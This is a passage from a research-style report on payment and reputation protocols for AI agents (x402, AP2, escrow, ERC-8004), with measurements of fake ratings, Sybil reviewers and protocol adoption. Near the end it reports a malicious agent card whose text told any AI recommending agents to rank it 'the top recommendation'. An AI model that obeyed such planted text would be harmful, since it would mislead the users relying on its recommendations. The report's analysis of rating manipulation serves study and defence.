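2. The server replies that payment is required, with the price, the address to pay and the kinds of payment it accepts.
3. The agent signs a transfer of $20 in a stablecoin and sends the request again with the signed transfer attached.
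4. The server passes the transfer to a facilitator, a service that checks payments and submits them to the blockchain. The facilitator confirms that the payment is valid.
5. The server translates the manual.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle, and the facilitator submits the transfer.
7. The server returns the translation with proof of payment.

The facilitator never holds the money, according to the internet company Cloudflare. It can't redirect the money either, because the agent's signature covers the amount, the recipient and the expiry time.

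The order of the steps gives each side some protection. If the translator's server crashes halfway through translating the manual, it never reaches step 6 and the company keeps its $20. If the company's agent empties its wallet during step 5, settlement fails and the translator keeps the file, though it has done $8 of work for nothing. But the translator's server runs the sequence and holds a valid signed payment from step 3 onwards, so a dishonest translator can settle at once and send back a blank file or nothing.

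x402's standard fixed-price scheme has no remedy for that. Coinbase tells developers that making payments final "puts the burden on buyers to choose who they pay". A refund is a new transfer that the seller may or may not decide to send. Coinbase's software lets buyers cap each payment, cap total spending over a period and restrict which sellers an agent may pay. It offers less help with choosing a seller. Its catalogue of paid services, the Bazaar, lists any service that has settled one payment through Coinbase's facilitator, and Coinbase advises buyers not to treat a listing as an endorsement. One payment is a low bar, especially since Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found that most recorded x402 payments on one major blockchain stayed within groups of linked accounts.

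Paying in small instalments would limit the company's losses. Coinbase's facilitator charges the seller a tenth of a cent per payment after the first thousand each month, so a translator could sell a twenty-page manual one page at a time for two cents in fees. The company would never have more than $1 at risk. This would protect it from a seller that disappears, but not from one that delivers all twenty pages in bad Portuguese.

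The x402 Foundation's *Signed Offers & Receipts*, an optional extension, has the seller's server sign an offer in step 2 and a receipt in step 7. The offer fixes the address of the service, the price, the payee and a time limit, five minutes by default, but has no field for quality or a delivery date. The foundation suggests using receipts for "verified purchase" reviews and as proof of delivery in disputes, but a receipt doesn't show what was delivered. It names the service, the payer and the time, and includes no fingerprint of the file. The server issues a receipt automatically with every successful response, so a buyer sent a blank file would get the same receipt as one sent a good translation. Coinbase's software leaves the extension off unless a developer adds it.

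### The $20 job in AP2

AP2's designers had a different worry, that an agent might misread its instructions or invent some. They wanted each payment to rest on "non-repudiable proof of intent" instead of a language model's interpretation. The proof consists of mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that the first version had separate mandates for the intent, the cart and the payment. The current version, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has one mandate for the checkout and one for the payment. Each can be open, setting limits, or closed, covering one exact purchase.

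Suppose an employee wants the translation done overnight:

1. The employee tells a shopping agent to buy a Portuguese translation for at most $20, and the agent writes these limits into two open mandates.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, shows the limits to the employee, who approves them. The signed mandates name the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
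3. The agent finds a translator, which signs a checkout with its terms and price.
4. The agent fills in two closed mandates for this purchase and signs them with its own key. A digital fingerprint ties both to the translator's signed checkout.
5. The company's bank or wallet provider checks the payment mandate against the limits and releases a payment credential.
6. The translator checks the checkout mandate in the same way, and its payment processor takes the money.
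7. The translator and the processor return signed receipts.

If the employee is present at purchase, they approve the exact checkout, so the open mandates are unnecessary. According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout can often serve the same purpose.

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, and steps 5 and 6 are good protection against one that overspends. The rule against buying twice on the same authority is weaker because the specification makes the agent itself responsible for following it. Under this rule, the agent must not present an open mandate again unless it has a receipt showing that the last attempt failed. The current version also doesn't cover delegation between agents, so the company can't use it to let its shopping agent pass a mandate to a second agent.

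The mandates give the translator strong evidence if the company later disowns the order. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists the information a market needs once agents can pay, including who authorised an action, what limits applied and whether the seller delivered the service. AP2 supplies evidence of authority and limits, but not of delivery. Its checkout receipt shows only whether the seller accepted or rejected the mandate, and a translator might accept days before the file is due.

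Authorisation mostly protects sellers. *AP2 Mandates*, which fits AP2 into the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting funds. PayPal expects mandates to give merchants stronger protection in disputes. Authorisation also protects the buying company, but from its own agent, which can't spend $200 on a $20 job.

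The seller's signature in step 3 is the part that could bind the seller. AP2 doesn't prescribe what a checkout contains, so the translator could sign a promise to deliver European Portuguese by Friday, with a refund if it gets the technical terms wrong. The company could then prove to an outsider what the translator had promised, which it couldn't do with A2A. But nothing requires a seller to sign such a promise, and AP2 leaves dispute resolution out of scope. It sets rules for checking that the records are genuine and match each other, and someone else has to decide what they mean.

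### Cards and the networks' schemes

When a buyer pays by card, a bank usually handles disputes. A buyer who complains that goods never arrived, or were not as described, can ask the bank that issued the card for a chargeback. The seller can contest it, and the card network's rules determine who bears the loss. Spark's *Dispute Resolution Without Chargebacks* traces the system to the US Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974. That law covers consumer credit, so a company buying a translation would depend mainly on the network's rules.

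The dispute system is expensive, and buyers abuse it. Spark cites Mastercard figures for 2025 of 261 million disputes and $33.79 billion in losses to merchants. That is about $129 per dispute, more than six times the price of the translation. Over 45% of the disputes involved legitimate purchases, so sellers have good reason to prefer final payment. Signed mandates should settle many false claims that the buyer never made the purchase, but they won't settle a complaint that the translation is in bad Portuguese.

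An AP2 buyer's protection therefore depends on the payment method. AP2's first version started with "pull" payments, such as credit and debit cards, which a buyer can dispute. If the company pays the same translator in a stablecoin, it has the same mandates but no chargeback. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (a third protocol abbreviated ACP) handles checkout at participating merchants. A buyer who pays by card there can also use the card's dispute process.

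The card networks are building their own records of what buyers allowed. Mastercard contributed its framework, Verifiable Intent, to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026, when Google contributed AP2. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reported that one working group would develop both. On 22 November Visa announced a new version of its agent wallet, Visa CLI, which verifies agents through payment credentials, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). Tying an agent to a card could make a new identity harder to get than a web domain, since card issuers normally check who their customers are.

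EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has released a broader draft framework for comment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), published on 2 October, describes "Intent Services" that would let the parties to a card payment register what a consumer authorised and retrieve it before, during or after the transaction. EMVCo may also develop ways to identify agents and to flag payments that involve one. Access after the transaction matters most for disputes. AP2 has no standard way for a bank to fetch a checkout mandate from the seller, and a shared service could fill that gap. But the service would record the consumer's intent, so a bank would still need other evidence of what the seller delivered.

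Sellers face many overlapping schemes, and PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises them not to wait for one to win. In September, Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were working to make their agent protocols interoperable, with the goal of simplifying payments for service providers, agent platforms and marketplaces (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). Connecting the protocols also makes their dispute rules more important, because the schemes must agree on whose rules apply when a purchase starts in one and settles in another.

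### Payment as a commitment device

The 2020 agenda lists currency, credit cards and consumer protection among the ways people solve commitment problems in trade. Agent payments reproduce some of these more fully than others.

Currency protects sellers from buyers who don't pay. A shopkeeper who takes cash doesn't need to believe a stranger's promise to pay next week. x402 does this well for software, so the company can no longer take the translation and keep its $20. But a buyer who pays first has in effect promised to cooperate unconditionally. Unless the translator cares about future business or fears some penalty, it does best to send nothing, and a company that expects this won't buy.

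Credit cards add a crude condition to payment. The seller keeps the money unless the buyer wins a dispute, which makes non-delivery less attractive. But a buyer can also threaten a false dispute to get a discount, which is the kind of coercion the 2020 agenda warned about.

Consumer protection law operates outside the payment system. It gives sellers duties whether or not they agreed to them, and public authorities can act for buyers whose losses are too small to sue over. None of these protocols creates such duties. Existing law still applies to sales made through them, but the buyer has to find the seller, and a company buying a translation is usually not legally a consumer.

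The theory calls for a payment that goes through if and only if the translator does the job. Escrow comes closest.

### Escrow between agents

An older version of x402's *FAQ* mentioned escrow only as a possible addition in a future specification. A developer proposed adding it in March 2026, and the project accepted the text in May. The x402 Foundation's *Scheme* calls this form of escrow auth-capture, after the way a hotel's card terminal first authorises an amount and later captures it.

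In the translation deal, the company signs a $20 payment, which a smart contract holds. After the translator delivers, a party called the capture authoriser either releases the money to the translator or returns it to the company. If nobody acts by a deadline, the company can take the money back itself. After a release, the capture authoriser can still order a refund until a second deadline. Base's *Refund a payment* notes that released money has already left escrow in the underlying contracts, so the refund has to come from other funds.

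| Method | What is promised, and by whom | Who enforces it | If the file never comes | If the translation is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x402, fixed price | The buyer's transfer of $20 | The blockchain | The buyer loses $20 unless the seller chooses to refund it | The same |
| x402 with escrow | The buyer's $20, under a release rule | A smart contract, on the capture authoriser's instructions | The buyer can reclaim it after the deadline, if the capture authoriser hasn't released it | The capture authoriser decides |
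| AP2 mandates | The buyer's authority to pay, and whatever terms the seller signs | Whoever handles disputes for the payment method | Evidence of the order, but no remedy in AP2 itself | Evidence of the agreed terms, if the seller signed any |
| Card | The card issuer's payment, subject to dispute | Banks and the card network | The buyer can seek a chargeback | The same, but it is harder to prove |

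Whether each side is protected depends on who the capture authoriser is. A translator in that role can take the $20 and deliver nothing, while a company in that role can keep both the translation and the money. A program that releases payment whenever a file arrives will pay even if the file is blank.

One reviewer raised this problem in the public discussion of the proposal, asking how anyone would decide whether a refund was due and what would happen in a dispute. The proposer, A1igator (2026), replied in *Add authCapture scheme specification* that this was up to each implementation. The reviewer objected that the seller's first reply would give the buyer an address but not explain how to claim a refund from it. He wanted the facilitator to be the capture authoriser, with rules in the standard. A1igator answered that this would give facilitators too much power, conflict with x402's principle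 of minimising trust, and rule out independent arbiters. The accepted text allows either a facilitator or a smart contract to be the capture authoriser and sets no rules for judging the work. Both sides had a point, because a fixed judge is easier for software to deal with, but a facilitator that checks signatures has no special ability to judge a translation.

An arbiter that makes mistakes can still make honest work pay. Suppose it reviews every job and refunds the buyer with probability p if the work is bad and, by mistake, with probability q if it is good. A translator that does the job properly expects 20(1 − q) − 8 dollars. A translator that sends junk at no cost expects 20(1 − p). Honest work pays at least as well if p − q ≥ 8/20, so the arbiter must be at least 40 percentage points more likely to refund bad work than good. A program that checks the file's language and length could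 catch the crudest fraud, but a seller could get past it with careless machine translation.

Reviewing every job is wasteful, but an arbiter that reviews only disputed jobs must deter false complaints. Disputing a good translation gains the company 20q dollars on average, so a non-refundable complaint fee above that amount removes the incentive. The fee must also stay below 20p dollars, or a company that received a bad translation won't bother to complain. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the fee must be more than $2 and less than $18. Unless someone else subsidises the arbiter, the fee has to cover the cost of a reviewer who reads Portuguese.

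Several projects are trying to supply the missing judge or do without one. x402r, the project behind A1igator's proposal, adds refund windows and arbiters for contested payments. Boson Protocol has a design that runs x402 escrow through its own contracts. Fortytwo's *x402Escrow concepts* describes a simpler rule, under which anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer if nobody has released the money within a set time, between five minutes and 24 hours. The buyer can then recover money from a seller that never replies, and nobody has to judge quality. According to Eco, the stablecoin company Circle released a Refund Protocol in 2025 that adds a dispute window to payments. MPP's *Refunds* says that MPP, another protocol for paying through web requests, has no refund procedure of its own. In its session mode, a buyer's deposit returns if the seller never claims it, but the seller decides when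 to claim.

Escrow is not yet a routine choice for x402 sellers. Coinbase's software for buyers accepts auth-capture payments by default on some networks, but Coinbase does not list auth-capture among the schemes its facilitator supports. The x402 Foundation's *Payment Schemes* also omits it, covering only fixed prices, prices up to a ceiling and payment in batches. A translator that wants to offer escrow may therefore have to find another facilitator as well as an arbiter. The seller also names the capture authoriser in its terms, so the company's agent has to decide whether to trust an arbiter the seller chose.

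## Field measurements of agent reputation records

A company deciding whether to trust a seller, or an arbiter the seller has picked, could check how either has behaved before. ERC-8004, the standard closest to the reputation systems in the 2020 agenda, is meant to provide such records. Its registries have been running on Ethereum since 29 January 2026, and anyone can read them. The evidence so far suggests that the records mostly wouldn't help a buyer.

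### The three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token. The token points to a registration file, stored elsewhere, that describes the agent and lists the addresses where other software can reach it. An owner can register an agent and add the file later, or never. Ratings are attached to the agent's number and transfer with the token, so a cheat could buy a good record.

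Each rating in the reputation registry consists of a number and up to two tags that name what the number measures, such as "quality" or "uptime". A reviewer can link a file with proof of payment or the task ID, but the registry doesn't check the file. Reviewers can withdraw a rating, though it stays visible, and anyone can attach a reply, such as a seller's proof that it gave a refund.

Anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the accounts the owner has authorised to manage it, and an owner can evade this restriction by opening another account. An autumn 2025 draft by De Rossi and colleagues was stricter. It required scores between 0 and 100 and let a client rate an agent only with the agent's signed permission. A developer in the draft's public discussion thread wanted the permission requirement removed, arguing that it discouraged feedback without improving it.

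The deployed registry has neither rule. Its designers had a good reason to drop the permission, since a seller that expects a bad review can refuse to sign. But the permission was the only step that tied a rating to a job the seller had accepted.

The validation registry would record checks by third parties. A seller asks a validator of its choice to examine a piece of work, and the validator posts a result from 0 to 100. The validator might run the job again with its own money at stake, or verify a cryptographic proof of which model produced the output. For a Portuguese translation, the validator could be a reviewer who reads Portuguese. This registry is the one most like the judge in the law merchant model, except that the seller picks the judge. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, reported that the registry's specification would not be final at launch.

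### Who registered

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on every registration and rating on Ethereum and two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from launch to 13 May 2026. It reports no working validation registry on any of the three, so its results cover only identity and reputation.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
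| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no proof of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

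Xiong and colleagues call the listed services "live" in their abstract, but they counted every service declared in a file, whether or not the service responded. Even by this generous count, only about 12,000 of the 173,473 agents declared any.

Owners created many of the others in bulk. On Ethereum, owners registered 48% of the agents in batches, and 1% of wallets held 58.5% of all agents. The same description of a trading agent appears on 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain. Some of this is innocent, since a large owner may be registering agents for its customers. A platform called Nookplot, for example, registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred almost all of them to separate addresses.

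In two smaller studies of Ethereum, most registered agents had no readable files or no reviewers. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents, all registered within eight hours of launch. Liu could retrieve and read the files of only 72. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David) found that about 95% of agents had no reviewers by 9 June, which fits the table, where 1,559 of 32,343 agents on Ethereum have ratings. It also found that agents rarely rate each other under their registered identities. Most ratings come from ordinary blockchain accounts, which people or software can run.

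### Ratings without customers

The share of agents with ratings probably makes Base look healthier than it is. More than half of its agents have ratings, but 11,800 of the rated agents had no registration file. The registry therefore offered no way to contact them or find out what they did, and it is hard to see how they got customers.

Payment records also give reason to doubt the ratings. Xiong and colleagues found that 93.8% of reviewers on Base had never sent anyone the kind of stablecoin transfer that x402 uses. This doesn't prove their ratings are false, since some may have paid another way or tried a free service, but it leaves buyers with no evidence that the ratings are real.

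To look for Sybils, they traced who first sent each reviewer's account money for blockchain fees, and flagged reviewers with the same source. Flagged reviewers wrote 41.4% of the ratings on Ethereum, 96.3% on BNB Smart Chain and 92.6% on Base.

Shared funding suggests common control but doesn't prove it. Xiong and colleagues left out money that came from smart contracts, but an exchange can pay thousands of unrelated customers from one ordinary account, and a marketplace can fund its users' wallets. In their Base data, 669 ratings cite a specific x402 payment, and all but one of those payments went into the escrow of a single marketplace. The payments were real, though a reviewer could have cited somebody else's. Yet the method flags 92.6% of ratings with a claimed payment proof on Base, the same share as ratings with no evidence. Fake sales would explain this, but so would real customers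 who got their first funds from one source.

The behaviour of some groups is more convincing. One operator on Base funded 80 reviewer accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never made another transaction. The main count leaves out funding by smart contracts, so it can miss groups like this one. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total, and 73% of their ratings were exactly 70.

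These are plainly not independent customers, but they aren't necessarily cheats, since a service that tests agents automatically would also leave long runs of similar ratings. Liu found that one address had written 645 of the 980 ratings of the earliest agents, and recorded this as a warning sign without calling it malicious.

Among agents on Ethereum that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points, and by nearly 16 for agents that listed a service. But on BNB Smart Chain they lowered it by 9. It is unknown whether any buyer lost money as a result, and Xiong and colleagues leave that question to later research.

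### Lifting a score to 90

The registry has no official score. It can average the ratings from reviewers that a buyer's agent trusts, but an unfamiliar translator may have no such ratings.

Suppose the buyer instead averages the ratings from everyone. If a seller with n ratings averaging m adds k false ratings of 100, the new average is (nm + 100k)/(n + k). This is at least 90 when k is at least n(90 − m)/10.

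| Existing ratings | Their average | False ratings needed | Cost on Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 1 | $0.003 |
| 4 | 60 | 12 | $0.03 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 | $0.03 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 1,000 | $2.70 |

Most agents have few ratings. For tags that appear to use a 0–100 scale, Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent on each blockchain needed one false rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

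The deployed registry accepts ratings up to 10³⁸ in either direction, so an attacker can submit one far above 100. A single rating of 190 raises an average of 80 over ten ratings to 90. An attacker can also lower a rival's average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

Honest reviewers can also distort the average, because they use different scales. Some ratings on Base record revenue in dollars, with a mean of about 1,640. Others record yes or no as 1 or 0, and on Ethereum reviewers have used the tag "review" for both five-point and hundred-point scales. A rating of 5 out of 5 would then lower the average of a seller whose other customers rate out of 100.

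### The price of a false record

The median fee for leaving a rating was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. Xiong and colleagues compared the Base fee with the x402 payments that agents there had received. The median was $0.70, or 259 times the fee for one false rating, and the mean was $16.74.

The $0.70 figure is a rough guide to what is at stake. It covers only agents with at least one payment that Xiong and colleagues could trace to them alone, and it excludes payments through escrow. It also measures the total an agent had received, which may be more or less than a dishonest agent could take from the next buyer. Some of that total may come from payments between linked accounts, which Ling and colleagues found to be common on x402.

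These problems are far too small to close the gap. If a cheat could take the whole $0.70 and the probability of another round is 0.8, the identity-cost condition from the theory requires a new trusted identity to cost at least $0.875. One false rating costs less than 1/300 of that. The $10 needed to deter the translation seller would buy about 3,700 ratings on Base. Registering a new agent adds only another blockchain fee.

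Requiring a long record doesn't protect buyers from false ratings, since a thousand of them cost $2.70. Ignoring suspicious ratings doesn't help much either, because nearly nine in ten rated agents on Base would have no ratings left.

### Ratings run by marketplaces and companies

A marketplace that handles the money has better information. The one behind nearly all the payment proofs on Base uses the Agent Commerce Protocol of Virtuals, a blockchain project. According to Xiong and colleagues, a sale there works as follows:

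1. The client opens a job, which names the seller and an expiry date and can name an evaluator.
2. The client pays into an escrow contract that all jobs share.
3. The seller does the work, and the evaluator may check it.
4. If the job succeeds, the contract pays the seller, minus fees for the platform and the evaluator. If it fails or expires, the client gets the money back.

The resulting record links a client, a seller, a sum of money and an outcome, which is most of what a trustworthy rating needs. But little of this information carries over to ERC-8004. The addresses at which Virtuals pays sellers don't match any wallet that agents have declared there, so Xiong and colleagues couldn't connect the payments to registered agents. A translator with hundreds of completed sales on the marketplace could therefore appear to be new in the public registry.

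Assay Protocol, which its developers described in the discussion thread, tries to build that connection by calculating a score from settled escrow payments and posting it to the reputation registry after each successful job. It had indexed 59 agents on Base. A failed job triggers no post, so the registry doesn't reflect the failure until the seller's next successful job. The score runs from 0 to 1,000, adding another scale to the registry.

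Other companies filter the public ratings instead. Quicknode (2026), which runs an explorer for ERC-8004, counts only ratings between 0 and 100 with tags from an approved list. These rules would exclude the rating of −155,000, but a false 100 with an approved tag would pass both checks. Helixa ignores the registry's average and computes its own "Cred Score" for agents on Base. Only buyers who use Helixa benefit from this score, and Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether it predicts good service.

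The Virtuals escrow shows how a central authority can improve a reputation system, since the operator can see which sales took place. But a marketplace that earns its income from sellers' fees has an incentive to favor sellers, much as a judge may be tempted by bribes. Public rating systems avoid that problem, but so far they have accepted almost any entry.

### Repairs

Xiong and colleagues propose six changes to the standard. All of them would help, though a determined cheat could get round several.

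| Problem | Proposed repair | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Empty registrations | One standard test of whether an agent is live, with inactive agents hidden from searches | A cheat can publish a valid file |
| Mixed scales | A list of tags with units and ranges, including one overall rating | False ratings on the right scale |
| Averages that are easy to move | A median or trimmed average, and a limit on each reviewer's influence | More reviewer accounts |
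| Ratings without customers | A required link to a payment or task, or at least separate counts of ratings with and without one | Sellers that buy from themselves |
| Cheap influence | A deposit that a reviewer can lose in a dispute, or more weight for larger payments | Someone has to judge the dispute |
| Sybil reviewers | Groups based on shared funding or verified identity, with a limit for each group | Cheats with several funders, and strangers who use the same exchange |

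The median protects against false ratings less than it might seem to. If a seller has ten honest ratings of 80, ten false ratings of 100 raise both the average and the median to 90, at a cost of three cents. The limit on each reviewer addresses a real abuse, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times, but reviewers can cheaply get around it by opening new accounts.

Requiring a payment works only if a fake sale costs something. A translator that buys its own $20 translation gets the $20 back. But if a marketplace kept 5% of each sale, every fake sale would cost the translator $1. A buyer who ignored sellers with fewer than ten sales would then force a cheat to spend the $10 that the theory requires. Honest newcomers would need to find ten customers who didn't apply this rule, a requirement much like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model. CryptoSlate points out that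 weighting ratings by payment also makes big spenders look trustworthy.

Requiring deposits from sellers is a better way to impose the cost, because an honest seller gets its money back. In the discussion thread, AgentBond's developers describe a system where an agent locks up money before taking a job and loses it to the client if it fails. Three reviewers see the request and the delivered work, and two must agree on the decision. If reviewers always caught a seller that sent nothing, a deposit of more than $8 would outweigh what the translator gains by cheating. They would still need to read Portuguese to catch a bad translation. AgentBond was running on a test network and was not part of the standard.

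An agent's ratings on different blockchains also need to be connected. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and their scores on one were unrelated to their scores on the other. The proposal *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would combine an agent's identities and ratings across blockchains. Xiong and colleagues think the ratings on each blockchain should become reliable first. Otherwise, someone could build a false record on whichever blockchain is cheapest and use it on all of them.

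There is no sign that ERC-8004 has adopted the repairs. Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to its proposers and revised the paper after hearing back, but in May and June the discussion thread was mostly outside developers presenting their own additions. In August, *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026), an Internet-Draft, said that the ecosystem had named a place for stronger evidence, the validation registry, and "left it empty". The draft proposes proof that an agent is running approved code, which would catch a swapped program but not an agent that translates poorly.

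In October, *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) still called ERC-8004 a proposed standard and treated its exposure to Sybils, or false identities, as an unsolved problem. By then, blockchain registries held more than 550,000 agent identities. The paper proposes limiting how much money false identities can attract instead of relying on a public score.

In AgentValve, agents extend trust to each other in fixed amounts, and a payment goes through only if a chain of these links from buyer to seller has enough unused trust to cover it. Suppose honest agents extend two links of $10 each to a cheat. The cheat can create thousands of identities that vouch for each other for $1,000 apiece, but every payment from an honest buyer must still cross one of those two links, so honest buyers can never have more than $20 at risk in total. A payment ties up trust along its route until the buyer reports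 on it. A good or neutral report frees that trust for reuse, and a bad one uses it up permanently.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. Losses stayed within the limit even with 10,000 false identities. Approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is reasonable for a $20 translation but too much for a payment of a few cents. The system also brings back two things that open registries were supposed to avoid: a starting set of agents that everyone has to accept as honest, and a fee that a new seller pays one of them for its first link.

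## Field measurements of actual use

Even a network as hard to cheat as AgentValve would not help the translation deal if no translator joined it. Companies and foundations publish many adoption figures for the new standards, but most measure support for a standard or the spread of its code. Few measure use, and even fewer show dealings between parties with separate interests, the subject of the 2020 agenda.

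### Endorsements, members and downloads

Lists of supporters are the weakest evidence of actual use, because a company can declare support for a protocol without running it. In April 2026 the Linux Foundation counted more than 150 organisations that supported A2A, up from more than 50 a year earlier, and more than 60 that supported AP2. The foundation also reported that firms in insurance, finance and supply chains were using A2A in production, but it gave no volumes.

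Joining a foundation usually costs money, so it shows a bit more commitment. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which hosts MCP and A2A, had 305 members in October. According to Axios, it started with fewer than 40 in December 2025. But the foundation also hosts other projects, and a member may use none of them.

Downloads of MCP's software kits have grown quickly. The Model Context Protocol Blog (2025) reported more than 97 million a month in December 2025. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Anthropic put the figure at more than 700 million by November 2026. But developers can download MCP without choosing it. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that OpenAI's toolkit for agents and LangChain, a popular library for building them, both download it automatically. Automated tests may also download a new copy each time they run. The downloads show that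 MCP has become a normal part of agent software, but not how many agents use it or for what.

In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) count more than 2,500 contributors to MCP. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 20 supported MCP and only six supported A2A. All six were enterprise platforms, so the consumer agents on that list could often reach tools through MCP but had no documented way to hire another agent through A2A.

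Calls are better evidence, since each one means that an agent tried to use a tool. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), MCP calls from ChatGPT users more than doubled in August 2026, to 98 times their January level. The foundation didn't give the January level, so the total could still be modest. Resend, an email service for software developers, passed a million calls in a single month, or about one every two and a half seconds. Many of these calls probably come from agents using services where their principals already have accounts, which takes little trust between strangers.

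### Public servers and agent cards

Researchers have also searched for services that an unfamiliar agent could find. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines that index internet-connected machines. Of the 28,715 candidate servers they found, 7,973 gave a proper MCP reply. The count excludes servers that run on a user's own computer.

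| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth sign-in | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The first row looks worse than it is, because most of the open servers in a random sample that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations. But one company had meant to keep its server internal, and it let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

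A sign-in step doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues fully tested 119 of the OAuth servers (about 5%) and found at least one flaw in each, some of which could let an attacker take over accounts. All 119 let new software register itself automatically, a method that MCP's maintainers now discourage and that accounted for many of the flaws. Servers that use newer methods may do better. The company with the Portuguese manual also can't tell from a sign-in step whether a seller is honest.

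Public A2A agents are much rarer. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid agent cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. This is probably an undercount, because they accepted only cards with every field that version 1.0 requires and could not see agents inside company networks, where much of A2A's use may be. Still, a company looking for a translator on the open web would have had few cards to choose from.

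A2A leaves authentication optional. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues rated 282 agent cards harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious, based on the cards' text and without testing the agents behind them. The malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency agent and contained an instruction for any AI system recommending such agents to make this one "the top recommendation".

In spring 2026, large websites had barely begun to advertise services to agents. In *Introducing the Agent Readiness score*, Jesus and Morrison started from the 200,000 most visited domains and found MCP server cards and API catalogues on fewer than 15 sites in total. The server card standard was still a draft, so a site could have run an MCP server without publishing a card.

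The table lists the latest figures from the weakest evidence of use to the strongest. A dash means nobody appears to have published a count.

| Kind of figure | MCP | A2A | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing organisations | – | More than 150 (Linux Foundation, April 2026) | A company has lent its name |
| Foundation members | 305 across all projects (Agentic AI Foundation, October 2026) | The same 305 | An organisation has joined the host |
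| Downloads | Over 700 million a month (Anthropic, reported by Faisal, November 2026) | – | Software includes the code |
| Agents with support | 20 of 30 (*The 2025 AI Agent Index*) | 6 of 30 (the same survey) | A product could use it |
| Public services | 7,973 servers (Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) | 310 cards (Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, November 2026) | An agent could find something to use |
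| Calls | 98 times January's level, for ChatGPT users (Agentic AI Foundation, August 2026) | – | Agents are using it |
| Payments | Not part of the protocol | Left to extensions such as AP2 | Money has moved |
| Dealings between independent parties | – | – | Separate parties rely on it |

### 136.7 million payments

The last two rows are easier to study for x402, because its stablecoin payments leave a public record. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million payments on the Base blockchain over the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. These were worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. A rougher count on the Solana blockchain found another 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million.

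Even the total depends on how x402 payments are defined, since nothing on the blockchain labels them. Ling and colleagues counted transfers that used the right kind of signed authorisation and went through one of 30 known facilitators. Without the second condition, the value on Base would have been $772 million. Counting every stablecoin transfer sent by any account that had ever relayed such an authorisation would have given $42.3 billion, nearly a thousand times their final figure.

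It is harder to tell how many of the payments were real purchases. Investigators of fake trading usually look for accounts that trade around the clock, in identical amounts, with money from a common source. But agents making real purchases also run at night, pay fixed prices of a fraction of a cent, and often get their money from one company account. Ling and colleagues therefore mainly checked whether the money ever left the payer's own group of wallets.

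They put wallets in the same group if one funder had supplied them and served almost nobody else, or if their addresses shared a pattern too unusual to be chance. They did not treat exchanges as a link, so this test is stricter than the one that flagged reviewers in ERC-8004's registry. Each payment then went into one of three classes:

- Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the payment took place in a group from which no money ever left.
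- Internal: payer and recipient were in the same group, but some money did leave it.
- Unattributed: the money went to a recipient outside any group that the payer was known to belong to.

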